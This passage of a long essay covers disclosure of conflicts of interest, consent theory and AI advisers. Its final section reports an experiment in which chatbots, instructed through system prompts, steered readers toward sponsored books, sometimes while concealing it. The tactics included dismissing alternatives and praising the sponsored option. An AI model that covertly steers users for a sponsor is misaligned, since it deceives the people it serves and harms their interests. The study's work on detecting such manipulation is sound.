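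*Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) describes another way disclosure can hurt a rational client. An expert sometimes stays silent because he does not know the answer. If the client knows he leans towards high values, she suspects he is hiding bad news and assumes a low value. When he really did not know, her estimate is less accurate than if she had not known about his bias. This harm arises when the bias is small.

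Such results depend on the client knowing how common each kind of bias is and drawing the right conclusions, which would be difficult for most investors. They give a broker no defence for failing to disclose a conflict, because a breach of loyalty does not depend on harm. But they do show that more information about a conflict can leave even a competent person worse off.

### Life insurance agents in India

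Field evidence shows that advisers can also respond to disclosure by moving the conflict somewhere else, which the laboratory games do not allow. For *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) trained people to pose as customers and visit life insurance agents in India. Most customers there who want to protect their families are much better off with term insurance, which pays out only if the holder dies within a set period, than with whole life insurance, which combines cover with savings. Anagol and colleagues calculate that term insurance plus a savings account can be worth over six times as much, but whole life policies pay agents far more. In 60 pilot visits by customers who needed term insurance, only 9 per cent of agents recommended it.

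From 1 July 2010, the Indian insurance regulator required agents to disclose their commissions on unit-linked policies, which invest the customer's premiums in shares. Anagol and colleagues compared visits to agents shortly before and after that date. Agents became much less likely to recommend unit-linked policies and instead recommended whole life policies, which paid higher commissions that they did not have to disclose.

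Agents evidently disliked telling customers about their commissions, so the rule affected their behaviour. However, customers who avoided a disclosed conflict faced a larger undisclosed one. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effects of other market changes at the same time. Commissions also do not explain all the bad advice. A survey of agents in the published version of the study, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017), suggests that some of them knew little about the products.

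The loan broker could do the same. If he had to disclose cash commissions but not bonuses for reaching a sales target, Lender B could pay him a bonus instead. Section 8.06 would still require him to disclose the bonus, but a regulator's form with a single box for commission would not.

Field studies of doctors give mixed results. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2020) reviews several. In one, patients told about their doctors' financial ties knew more about those ties, but trusted the doctors no less and were just as likely to keep their appointments. Another found that a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, both branded and generic. A third found that when states published payments from drug companies, payments fell for doctors who had taken less than $100 and rose for those who had taken more.

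### Advisers who refuse the conflict

The advisers in the experiments with coins, houses and lotteries could not avoid their conflicts of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) studied what happens when advisers can avoid them.

The advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and knew exactly how many were filled in. Advisees saw only nine of the dots and had to estimate the total, earning $5 if they came within ten. In the first experiment, every adviser had a conflict of interest because they earned more if the advisee guessed too high. As before, disclosure backfired. The average advice was about 92 dots too high with disclosure and 29 too high without it, and advisees did worse when the conflict was disclosed.

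In the second experiment, 101 advisers could choose to earn $5 if the advisee was accurate, or accept a conflict and earn $10 if the advisee guessed at least 100 dots too high. When nobody would find out, 63 per cent accepted the conflict, compared with 33 per cent when they knew the advisee would see their choice. With disclosure, advisees got the right answer 35 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent without it. Most of the advisers who turned the conflict down gave an ethical reason.

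A third experiment, with 248 advisers, found the same pattern. Without disclosure, 39 per cent of advisers accepted the conflict, compared with 16 per cent of those who had to disclose it. Another group could choose whether to disclose, knowing that their advisees would learn if they declined, and about 24 per cent accepted the conflict. Everyone in this group who rejected the conflict chose to tell the advisee, as did slightly more than half of those who accepted it. Advisees were correct about half the time whether disclosure was required or optional, and 30 per cent of the time without it.

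Advisees gained mainly because fewer advisers had a conflict. The 14 advisers in the third experiment who accepted a conflict and had to disclose it overstated the number by 146 dots on average, almost the same as the advisers who accepted a conflict in secret, and their advisees earned slightly less. (In the second experiment, advisees in that position did do better than those who were kept in the dark, but both groups were small.)

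Advisers in these experiments could also refuse the conflict at little cost. They could still earn $5 if they did, and they did not have to give up a salary or persuade an employer to change how it paid staff. A broker who lives on lenders' commissions may not have that option. The disclosure was also certain, complete and impossible to evade, unlike disclosure under the Indian insurance rule.

### Reputation and competition

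Most advisers want to keep their clients, but a one-off game with strangers leaves out that motive. Deck and Tracy added it to the coin-jar experiment. In their 72-person experiment, investors chose between two jars they couldn't see, relying on an expert's estimate of each. An expert earned 75 cents whenever an investor chose them as an adviser, and 50 cents more if the investor then took jar A. Afterwards, investors learned the value of their jar, got a rough indication of the other's value, and rated the expert from one to five stars. Later investors could see the average rating, and an extra star over a rival raised an expert's chance of being chosen by about 32 percentage points.

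When investors did not know about the bonus, experts valued the same jar about 11 cents lower as jar A than as jar B, a difference indistinguishable from zero. When investors did know, experts valued it 52 cents higher as jar A. That difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but only marginally so after allowing for repeated estimates from the same person. For any given pair of estimates, investors were about 10 percentage points more likely to take jar A after disclosure, and they did not rate the biased experts significantly lower.

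These results are evidence that investors were protected by reputation rather than by disclosure. Experts stayed honest because they wanted investors to choose them again, and they seem to have felt free to stop once the conflict was disclosed. The payments may explain part of the result, since an expert earned more from being chosen than from steering an investor to jar A. A broker who expects to see the borrower only once and to make £320 by steering her has much less reason to protect his rating.

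Anagol and colleagues tested the effect of competition in a field experiment. Some of their pretend customers mentioned that they had already talked to another agent, while others mentioned a friend. When customers needed term insurance but had heard good things about whole life, mentioning another agent made agents about 10 per cent more likely to recommend term insurance. They usually recommended it alongside whole life insurance.

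Other researchers have found that disclosure itself reduces bias when experiments are more like markets. Koch and Schmidt found this when advisers could build a reputation and their listeners received feedback, and Church and Kuang found it when listeners could punish bad advice. Sah later found that disclosure also reduced bias among people playing the part of doctors, whose professional norms put patients first.

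### Do the favourable results carry over to practice?

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these three sets of results depend on lies that were unrealistically easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a very narrow range for the true value, so once the answer came out, a listener could often see that an adviser had gone outside the range and must have lied. In Church and Kuang's experiment, listeners could have a bad adviser punished automatically, and Church and Kuang accept that real investors often cannot tell bad advice from bad luck. In some of Sah's experiments, the "doctors" knew that the option they recommended was worse, while the financial advisers could tell themselves that it might be better. With that difference removed, Cain and Banker say, the results show only that disclosure can reduce deliberate lying.

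Most conflicted advisers believe what they say. Cain and Banker cite doctors who took consulting fees from opioid manufacturers and could plausibly think the drugs were right for patients in pain. Disclosure cannot shame doctors into correcting a bias they do not notice, and patients have no way to expose it.

Cain helped to run the experiments that these favourable studies challenged, so he is partly defending his own earlier work. But the objection is specific, and it also applies to *Nothing to Declare*, which Cain and Banker do not discuss. The advisers in that study knew the exact number of dots, so those who accepted the conflict could profit only by knowingly misleading someone. A broker who thinks that £400 could never sway him would feel less need to refuse it. On the other hand, the advisers who refused the conflict did so before giving any advice. Their refusal depended on how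 they expected a disclosure to look, and a broker may dislike admitting to £400 even if he is certain of his own honesty.

Deck and Tracy's result is harder to dismiss on these grounds. They used coin jars so that experts could always claim to have made an honest mistake, and investors learned the value of the second jar only roughly. Even in this more realistic test, reputation from the rating system kept the advice unbiased, but adding disclosure made the advice worse.

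### When disclosure helps, and through whom

The most dependable benefits of disclosure come from its effect on the adviser. An adviser who would be embarrassed to declare a payment may refuse it, or a firm may stop offering it, which protects even clients who never read the disclosure. Sah and Loewenstein find the same effect in other fields. Restaurants in Los Angeles became cleaner when they had to display hygiene grades, and car manufacturers improved their designs when they had to disclose how easily their cars rolled over. Drug companies in Washington, D.C. gradually spent less on marketing, including gifts to doctors, after they had to report it. In such cases the people making the disclosure can change what they disclose. The Indian agents could too, but the easiest way for them to do so was to sell a worse product.

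Disclosure also helps clients who know how much to discount conflicted advice. Cain suggests that institutional investors and experienced lawyers may be able to judge this because they deal with the same kinds of adviser repeatedly. Home buyers and patients usually cannot. A second opinion can help clients without that experience. In the last study of the 2011 article, people gave less weight to a conflicted adviser when they also heard from an unconflicted one. But according to Loewenstein and colleagues, this worked only if both pieces of advice arrived together, each with a disclosure of the adviser's interests, and the conflicted advice was clearly biased. A borrower who asks a friend about a broker's recommendation a week later meets few of these conditions.

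The disclosure rule would help the borrower most if it led the broker to take the same fee from every lender so that he didn't have to explain the £400. If he keeps the £400 and explains it to her face to face, she may get worse advice than if he had said nothing, and find it harder to refuse that advice. The SEC's preference for reducing a conflict before asking for consent to it fits this evidence better than a rule that treats a clear disclosure and a signature as enough.

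## Can consent be valid without understanding?

Many people agree to conflicts of interest that they have not understood, and philosophers disagree about whether their consent is valid. Most of this debate concerns medicine, where an operation without the patient's consent would be an assault. The same question arises when a borrower lets her broker keep a commission without understanding how it might affect his advice. Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), calls consent valid if it releases someone from a duty.

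### A patient who tells the surgeon to decide

Suppose a patient needs a new hip. Her surgeon explains the operation and its main risks, and describes two suitable implants. She finds the comparison hard to follow and says, "You're the expert. You decide." He has no reason other than her health to prefer either implant.

Suppose the surgeon owns the company that makes one of the implants. He tells her this plainly and adds that he will make money if he uses it. She takes this as good news, because she thinks someone who makes implants must know a lot about them, and again tells him to decide. She could repeat what he told her, but she does not see that the money may influence which implant he chooses for her hip.

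### Authority and protection

Requiring a patient's consent to surgery respects her authority over her own body. It also protects her interests, because she can refuse anything that looks bad for her.

Respecting a patient's authority and protecting their welfare can require different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* discusses an adult Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds. Doctors must respect the refusal even though the patient may die as a result, so the consent rule upholds the patient's authority but does not protect the patient's health. In research on anonymised health records, by contrast, the main risk to patients is a data leak. Few patients could judge how secure a database is, so asking each of them for consent would do little to protect them, and good security and privacy law would do much more.

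Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) argue in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* that consent also cannot make up for poor protection. Their subject is AI tools in hospitals. A doctor who has good reason to think a tool is faulty, they argue, cannot justify using it by asking the patient's permission, because patients cannot assess or correct the fault. By the same reasoning, the hip patient's agreement would not excuse a surgeon for fitting an implant he knew was defective.

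### The case for requiring understanding

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp gave an influential defence of the view that valid consent requires understanding in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). They hold that a patient who consents is authorising what the surgeon does, and that she can do this autonomously only if she understands the facts she would consider relevant to her decision. Disclosure is a means to this understanding. A patient who is herself a hip surgeon may already know everything she needs to, and her consent can be valid even if her doctor explains nothing.

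This is the standard view in bioethics, and the main codes of research ethics contain versions of it. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, tells researchers to disclose their funding and any possible conflicts of interest, and to make sure that people have understood before asking for their consent. Defenders of the view need not demand complete understanding, since a patient might need to grasp only the rough size and likelihood of the most common and most serious harms.

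On this view, the patient can validly leave the choice of implant to a surgeon who has no conflict, because she knows that she is handing it over and roughly what depends on it. If the surgeon owns the implant company, her consent fails because she has not realised that profit might influence his choice, which most patients would want to know. Without that understanding, her consent neither expresses her authority nor protects her.

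The drawback of requiring understanding is that much existing consent would be invalid. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent*, cite a survey of American patients in cancer trials. Twenty-nine per cent wrongly believed researchers had already proved the trial treatment to be the best for their cancer, and another 40 per cent were unsure. Almost two-thirds did not recognise that the trial carried risks beyond those of standard care. If the standard view is right, many such trials wrong their participants and ought to stop, but hardly anyone in the field has called for that.

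Experts also hesitate to apply the view that valid consent requires understanding. Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt asked a panel to agree on the facts people must understand to give valid consent to a biobank, a store of blood and tissue for research. The panel then learned that a third of potential participants still did not understand all of these facts after reviewing them and retaking the test. For several of the facts, more than 30 per cent of the panel were unwilling to exclude people who had not understood. The experts may only have cared less about understanding when the risks were low, but their unwillingness is hard to reconcile with the list they had just agreed.

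### Proper disclosure with less understanding

In *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, Sreenivasan (2007) develops an argument first published in *The Lancet* in 2003. He thinks that the standard view confuses an aspiration with a minimum standard. Researchers should explain a study properly and hope that people understand it, but they are not solely responsible if people don't, and a participant's consent can still be valid.

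Sreenivasan's central example is a trial that an independent committee has approved and that is a good choice for the participants even if its value to science is ignored. Misjudging the risks of such a trial does not harm a participant, because the committee has already protected her interests. Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, replies that very few trials are like this. Even a comparison of two standard treatments usually involves blood tests, scans or lumbar punctures that the patients do not need. Extending Sreenivasan's argument to all low-risk trials would undermine it, since participants would be taking on extra risk without understanding it.

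Bromwich's objection limits the number of trials that qualify, but a reliable outside judgement may still protect the patient as consent would, in place of her own understanding. The hospital's approval of both implants comes close to such a judgement when the surgeon has no conflict. When he owns the company, the approval shows that both implants are acceptable, but not that he picked the one that suits her better. Somebody without a stake would have to assess that choice.

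Sreenivasan also suggests that, after a favourable independent review, an ignorant decision to join a trial should be treated like an ignorant decision not to join. Bromwich disagrees, because a person who refuses out of ignorance may miss a benefit but nobody has wronged her, whereas her consent permits someone to do what would otherwise violate her rights. A refusal therefore upholds her authority even if she understands very little. The hip patient may turn down a surgeon who sells implants just because the arrangement makes her uneasy.

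### What must be disclosed and what must be understood

Millum and Bromwich give a more general reason for separating disclosure from understanding. They imagine a researcher testing a drug with risks A, B and C. She tells a volunteer about A and B and says that there may be others. If nobody yet knows about C, his consent seems valid. If she knows about C but tells him the same things, his consent seems invalid, although he understands just as much.

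They conclude that his consent is invalid because the researcher took illegitimate control of his decision by hiding risk C. To avoid this, she must disclose any information she has that she has reason to think is relevant to his decision and judges he would reasonably expect to hear. She must also explain it in a way she has reason to think he can follow. Explaining the risks in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish controls his decision as much as not disclosing them would.

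The volunteer needs to understand much less. He must know that the researcher is asking for his consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is agreeing to. If a doctor asks to take blood and the patient thinks the question is about traffic, his "yes" is not consent to the blood draw. But the patient can consent without understanding the risks or the doctor's purpose, just as someone can lend a friend a car without knowing why the friend needs it.

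On this account, the hip patient's consent to the operation is valid if the surgeon clearly explained his ownership of the company and had no reason to think she had misunderstood. She knows he will replace her hip with an implant he chooses. If he had hidden his ownership from her, her consent would be invalid.

Millum and Bromwich say that a person must understand how her consent changes what the other party may do. The surgeon's finances are part of the background when the patient agrees to the operation, like the friend's reason for borrowing the car, but they are what she has to permit when he asks her to accept his conflict of interest. She thinks that the company simply makes him a better judge of implants, so she does not realise that she is releasing him from anything. By Millum and Bromwich's standard, she has agreed to the hip replacement but not to the conflict.

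This standard is modest even when applied to the conflict. She would have to understand that he may now choose her implant even though he would gain from one of the choices, but not how much he would gain or how far it might sway him. People in the comprehension studies and experiments found those last two facts the hardest to use.

Pinto reaches a similar result from a different principle in *When understanding fails*. Pinto holds that people must understand any feature of an arrangement that breaks the norms of the medical practice they know. Some Covid vaccine trials gave people increasing doses until they became ill, and Pinto argues that participants who did not understand this did not validly consent. Patients do not normally expect a surgeon to profit from the choice of implant, so the hip patient would also have to understand that the surgeon profits.

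A surgeon may be wrong to go ahead even with valid consent. Millum and Bromwich imagine Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains an experimental brain implant and probably misses the serious risks. On their account, his consent may be valid, but enrolling him may still be wrong, because doctors also have a duty to help people decide well, and this duty is stricter when more is at stake. Consent with little understanding can respect Billy's authority, while the doctor's duty of care protects his interests. That protection is less reliable for the hip patient, because the surgeon who ought to correct her mistake makes money if she keeps it.

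### A thumbs-up from someone who cannot know the risks

Dougherty doubts that so little understanding is enough. For example, a refugee might be trapped in a shelter that mortar fire has partly destroyed. A medic could pull the refugee out at once, with a 50 per cent risk of paralysis. Engineers could do it safely later, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the shelter will collapse and kill the refugee before they arrive. The medic and the refugee share no language. The medic uses gestures to convey the idea of moving the refugee, who gives a thumbs-up.

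The medic has hidden nothing, and the refugee knows what the medic is offering to do. But Dougherty holds that the refugee's thumbs-up is not valid consent, because the refugee doesn't know the risk of paralysis or the alternatives. The medic must instead do whatever is best for the refugee. A thumbs-down might still matter, which fits Bromwich's point about refusal.

Dougherty accepts that people can take responsibility for some of their ignorance. Someone who chooses not to read an information sheet of reasonable length cannot complain later that she did not know what was in it. Someone who tries and fails to understand a side effect can still accept the risk if she knows roughly how likely and how serious it is. In this way, the hip patient could accept the risks of choosing between two implants. It would be much harder for her to accept the risk that comes with the surgeon's company,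 because nobody can tell her how likely it is to lead him to the worse implant, and he may not know himself.

Dougherty thinks that breaching a duty to disclose does not invalidate consent if the duty exists for the public's benefit. A politician who hides a campaign donation wrongs the public, but is not trespassing when a neighbour invites them to dinner, even if the neighbour would have objected to the donor. The surgeon's patient has her own reason to understand his conflict of interest, because his company could affect which implant he puts into her. So Dougherty's point may not apply to her, even if it applies to declarations that doctors make so that the public can hold them to account.

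### Consent as the waiver of a particular protection

Manson and O'Neill's *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007) treats consent as a controlled and specific waiver of obligations that people already have to one another, such as the duties not to assault or deceive. A patient who agrees to a hip replacement waives her protection against being cut open for that one operation and keeps all her other protections. The waiver requires communication, so the surgeon must be honest and accurate and tell her what is relevant in terms she can follow. No consent can be fully specific or explicit, so a longer form is not always better.

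Other philosophers read them differently on how much the patient must understand. Dougherty takes them to require her to understand everything that the surgeon must disclose, because communication succeeds only when she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites them for the argument that patients may need only ready access to information about risks, in case they suspect abuse. Both readings could be partly right if the patient has to understand the waiver itself but needs only access to the remaining details.

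On this account, a patient who tells her surgeon "you decide" hands over the choice of implant but does not release him from his obligation to make that choice for her benefit. A surgeon who owns the implant company therefore has to ask for a separate waiver. If she replies, "Good, then you'll know which one is best," he can tell that she has not understood the request, and he has to try again.

If the principal never understands the disclosure, her waiver of the fiduciary's loyalty fails and she keeps its protection. Manson and O'Neill's account therefore protects her interests best when her consent fails. It can respect her authority only over what she has understood well enough to waive.

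They also observe that a patient who understands little of a disclosure may reasonably take it as a sign that the doctor is trustworthy, because the doctor "is not trying to hide anything". This inference is risky when the disclosure concerns a conflict of interest, because disclosing a conflict can make advice more biased, as it did in the coin-jar experiment.

### Consent that rests on trust

People who join medical research often make no use of the information they receive and agree because they trust the researchers. Kongsholm and Kappel (2017), in *Is consent based on trust morally inferior to consent based on information?*, conclude that consent based on trust protects autonomy and voluntariness, and guards against manipulation and exploitation, no less well than consent based on information.

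Martin (2023), in *Trustworthiness as information*, argues that someone's trustworthiness is itself a kind of information, and that having it can satisfy the requirement of understanding even when a person knows little about the act. People who delegate a task often know little about how the other person will do it and rely on trust. Burgess (2025), in *Reconstituting informed consent to be relational*, describes consent as a way of saving effort. People sense, often before conscious thought, how important a decision is and how trustworthy the people and the setting seem, and then judge how much effort the decision deserves.

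When the surgeon has no conflict of interest, this account fits the patient better than any account in which she weighs up implants herself. She uses her authority to choose who will decide, and the surgeon's duty to act for her protects her interests when he decides. A patient who insisted on understanding every choice would benefit little from having an expert.

Trust is a much weaker reason to accept the surgeon's conflict. Fiduciary law forbids conflicts because the principal usually cannot tell whether money has influenced the fiduciary. To waive that protection sensibly, the patient needs some reason to think that the company will not influence the surgeon, or that its influence will not matter. If her only reason is that she trusts him to put her first, her reasoning is circular, because it assumes the loyalty that the rule is meant to protect.

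Waiving a protection out of trust is not always circular. Someone who lends money to her sister without a written contract gives up a legal safeguard, but she may have thirty years of evidence that she does not need it. The hip patient has met her surgeon twice and trusts him mainly because surgeons have a duty to act for their patients. He is now asking her to relax part of that duty. If he assures her that owning the company won't affect his judgement, she has to rely on the word of the person whose judgement is in question.

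A patient who consents to her surgeon's conflict of interest does not give up his loyalty altogether, since he must still choose the implant that is best for her. But if her new hip wears out after eight years, she will not know whether he chose the worse implant or she was unlucky. By consenting, she gives up the protection of the ban on conflicts, which would have spared her from having to find out.

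### Trust that rests on something outside the surgeon

Defenders of trust can reply that the patient may have grounds for trust other than the surgeon's loyalty. Suppose a public registry records how long every implant lasts, and shows that the surgeon's product does as well as its rival and that his patients do as well as other surgeons' patients. The patient can then rely on evidence that he did not produce and cannot alter, so her reasoning is no longer circular.

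The evidence has to bear on the conflict, though. A medical licence is good evidence that a surgeon can operate, but weak evidence that he will resist a profit. A record from the years before he bought the company shows how he chose when he had nothing to gain. *Proxies of Trustworthiness* (Harvey and Laurie, 2024) examines the outward signs that people rely on in health research and offers a framework for assessing, maintaining and, when necessary, replacing them. A registry that stopped collecting results would need the same scrutiny.

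The patient probably understands the registry no better than she understands implants, so she is now trusting the registry instead. That still helps because the registry's staff gain nothing from the choice of her implant, and other surgeons and rival manufacturers can spot errors that she would miss. She only needs to know what the registry found and that her surgeon does not control it. How to build checks that deserve this trust is a question about institutions.

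But the reply also leaves trust-based consent with a smaller role. If the registry's evidence is sound, it protects her whether she consents because of it or for no reason at all. Her consent adds her authority over the decision, including the freedom to refuse a surgeon who sells implants even if his results are excellent.

### Consenting to rules instead of acts

A donor to a biobank cannot consent to each study that will use her blood, because researchers have not yet planned most of them. She can instead give broad consent, which covers future research within stated limits. American federal regulations have allowed this since 2018. Segerdahl (2017) describes a model in which the biobank explains why it cannot name the studies, says what kinds of research it supports, and tells donors that they can restrict the use of their samples. Segerdahl approves of how this model combines information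 with trust, and warns against treating them as two separate forms of consent.

A donor who agrees to this is consenting to a form of governance. She needs to understand who will decide, within what limits, and how she can restrict or end her participation, but not any particular study. Beskow and Weinfurt found that even that can be too much for some people to understand.

A patient who says "You decide" consents to a very simple form of governance, in which one person decides and no further rules apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that bioethicists usually disapprove of giving a doctor this freedom over everything, but a delegation the patient can revoke at any time is easier to accept. The hip patient has delegated one choice, to a surgeon with no reason to choose badly, and can change her mind until the operation.

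When the surgeon owns the implant company, whether a patient can validly consent without understanding the conflict depends on the rules for choosing implants. If the hospital lets surgeons with such interests choose implants as they see fit, a patient who accepts this rule is no better off than if she had simply trusted her surgeon, because nobody else controls the choice. Her consent also comes close to a blanket release from the duty of loyalty, which courts are unlikely to enforce under fiduciary law.

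Suppose instead that a colleague with no stake must choose the implant whenever the surgeon owns the manufacturer. The patient can understand this rule without knowing anything about hips or guessing how far profit might sway the surgeon. But the rule largely removes the conflict, so she has little left to consent to. Consent to governance matters more in intermediate arrangements, such as a rule that lets the surgeon use his own implant if an independent colleague reviews each choice and the patient may ask for the other implant.

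Rules like these can protect her interests even if she does not understand them, because the colleague will still review the choice. They do less to protect her authority, because she has agreed to a procedure whose results she cannot foresee and may have had little choice about it. Spector-Bagdady and London criticise the "front-door consent" that clinics ask for on arrival, when a patient's only alternative is to go without care there.

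According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the need for robust consent tends to be greater when the procedure is riskier, and when the practitioner has a conflict of interest and is unsupervised. The hip patient would therefore need to understand the most when understanding is hardest for her. Supervising the surgeon reduces how much she has to understand, but explaining his company to her again may not.

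## Do people notice and resist conflicts of interest in AI advisers?

Suppose the borrower asks a chatbot to find her a loan, and Lender B pays the company behind the chatbot £400 for every customer it sends. She faces the same conflict of interest as she did with the broker, but it is less clear who owes her loyalty.

### Who owes loyalty when software gives the advice

In a legal article on AI and personhood, Powell explains that the Restatement (Third) of Agency requires both principal and agent to be persons, so it treats a computer program as merely an instrument of whoever uses it. Computer scientists, however, use "AI agent" to mean an AI system that pursues a goal and takes actions on a user's behalf, such as booking a flight. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, advise against applying agency law directly to such systems. They instead use it to specify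 the harms that engineers should prevent, and find that current computer science has no equivalent of the duty of loyalty or the rules on conflicts of interest.

Other proposals place the duty on companies. The developer trains the model behind an AI agent, and the deployer offers the agent to users. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), argues that both should be fiduciaries, especially in areas such as finance and health care. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) answers the objection that a tool cannot owe anyone loyalty by arguing that the duty would bind the companies that design and deploy the tool.

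Companies that offer AI assistants can also have conflicts of interest. Amazon's shopping assistant can buy goods for a customer from other websites, but Amazon gains if the customer stays in its app and buys from its advertisers. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, Amazon does not tell users how the assistant weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives, and no rule currently requires developers and deployers to disclose such conflicts.

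Disclosure is also harder when companies share the duty. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does, whereas agency law assumes one principal and one agent. A lender might instruct the model on its website to favour Lender B without the model's developer knowing, while the lender knows little about how the developer trained the model. Neither company could then disclose everything that might bias the advice.

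Erickson notes that chatbots currently owe users no fiduciary duty. The companies that run them may be closer to the car dealers in *Hopcraft*, whom the judges compared to a search engine, than to a broker who has promised to act for the borrower. A company that owes users no loyalty does not need their informed consent to a conflict of interest. Recent experiments suggest how meaningful that consent would be if the law required it.

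### Advertising in chatbots

Companies have begun to sell advertising around AI answers. Google extended advertising in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, to desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, *Just Ask for a Table*, 2026). OpenAI introduced advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. Users could avoid them by paying for a more expensive plan or accepting fewer free messages a day (*Monetizing Intelligence*, 2026). On 31 August, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's advertisements were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

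*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compared companies' published advertising policies as of May 2026. OpenAI promised to label advertisements, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. Microsoft placed advertisements below its Copilot assistant's answers. Google's policy allowed them above or below an AI Overview and, in some countries, within it. The search company Perplexity stated that advertisers could not pay to appear among its related products, and Anthropic promised to keep its Claude assistant free of advertising.

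None of these policies lets an advertiser pay to change the wording of an answer, so the experiments below mostly concern something companies could do but have not announced. It would be easy, since a deployer can steer a model with a sentence or two in the system prompt, a set of instructions, normally hidden from the user, that the model receives before the user's message.

Users' tastes also give companies a reason to keep advertisements inconspicuous. In *LLMAdBench*, a study of 258 chatbot conversations, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare versions of the same answer that differed only in the position of an advertisement. People tended to prefer versions with less noticeable advertisements. When the advertisement was labelled "Sponsored", their preference shifted towards placing it at the end. A company that makes its conflict easy to see may therefore make its product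 less pleasant to use.

### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) is the most detailed test of whether people notice a biased chatbot. The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 and expected to receive it. A random fifth of the books each person saw counted as sponsored, so on average these were no better or worse than the others.

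One group used an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books at the top of each page. The other four groups talked to a chatbot, running on one of five leading models, that suggested five books at a time. In the first chatbot group, it listed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the second, it had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. The third group talked to the same persuasive chatbot, but read a warning that it would promote some books and saw a "Sponsored" label beside those books. In the fourth, the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

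| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Correct detection | Change in share keeping the book after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first, neutral wording | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | −5.2 points |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
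| Chatbot told to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

People chose sponsored books about as often when they simply talked to a chatbot as when they used the search engine. The rate more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them, and all five models were about equally effective.

People who saw the warning and labels chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often, a difference that could be due to chance. The margin of error allows for a reduction of up to 15 points, so the experiment does not show that labels have no effect. The two groups also took part in separate rounds, in January and February 2026. Even with a 15-point reduction, 46 per cent of people would have chosen a sponsored book, compared with 20 per cent if they had chosen at random.

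The detection figures combine two questions. Participants said whether they had noticed any bias or steering and, if so, which books they thought the system had favoured. Anyone who noticed nothing scored zero. With the unlabelled persuasive chatbot, only 22.3 per cent noticed anything, but about 80 per cent of the books they named were sponsored.

Labels roughly doubled the detection score, to 35.1 per cent. The score may understate how many people saw the labels, because someone who regards a labelled advertisement as normal might not call it bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants noticed that a book was sponsored but did not use this to judge what the chatbot told them. The investors who read the draft of Form CRS had the same difficulty using what they read about firms' financial ties.

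### Where the persuasion was

Salvi and colleagues then analysed the conversations to see how the models persuaded people. The unlabelled persuasive chatbot wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and often tied the sponsored book to the reader's tastes. It described the other books flatly or added caveats. Plainly false claims were rare.

Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had been lukewarm about the alternatives. Praise for the sponsored book was not significantly linked to their choice, probably because the chatbot praised nearly all the sponsored books. These links may not be causal, since the models' tactics varied in response to each conversation.

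If they are causal, they show a serious weakness in labels. The label appeared beside the sponsored book, but the chatbot did much of its steering in what it wrote about the other four. A chatbot that labels Lender B as sponsored could still put a borrower off Lender A by remarking that some customers find its application process slow, and she would have no reason to connect that remark with the label.

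The chatbot was less persuasive when it concealed its promotion of sponsored books, because it toned down its persuasive tactics to avoid notice. But people still chose sponsored books twice as often as they would have by chance, and fewer than one in ten could identify which books the chatbot had promoted.

### Approval after learning the truth

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent of each group kept the book. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The second choice was a small test of ratification, because participants decided whether to stand by a transaction after learning how the chatbot had influenced it.

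About 5 percentage points fewer people kept their books in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot. Salvi and colleagues conclude that people largely stood by their choices. But only about 38 per cent of these groups had kept the book to begin with, so the drop was roughly one in seven of those people. Some of the others had chosen an unsponsored book and had learned nothing that should change their minds.

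The fall was as large among people who had seen the warning and labels as among those who had not. Some of them evidently learned something new from the explanation afterwards, perhaps that the researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue for certain books. If so, the labels had not disclosed every material fact.

The test has weaknesses as evidence about ratification. When the researchers offered $2 in a pilot, almost everyone took the money, although the average price of a book in the catalogue was $7.40. Most participants seem to have cared little about the books, so keeping one is weak evidence that they approved of how the chatbot sold it. They also could not go back and choose another book, which put them in the same position as a borrower who learns of the commission after taking the loan.

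A sponsored book was also no worse than the others on average, whereas Lender B's loan costs the borrower £230 more than Lender A's. She might be much less forgiving than someone who had merely ended up with a different novel. The experiment covered a single session of shopping for e-books, and people may take more care over a loan, though they may also find it harder to judge. (The researchers later found that they could not deliver the books and paid people their retail price, but nobody knew this while the experiment was running.)

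### What models do when a sponsor's interest is at stake

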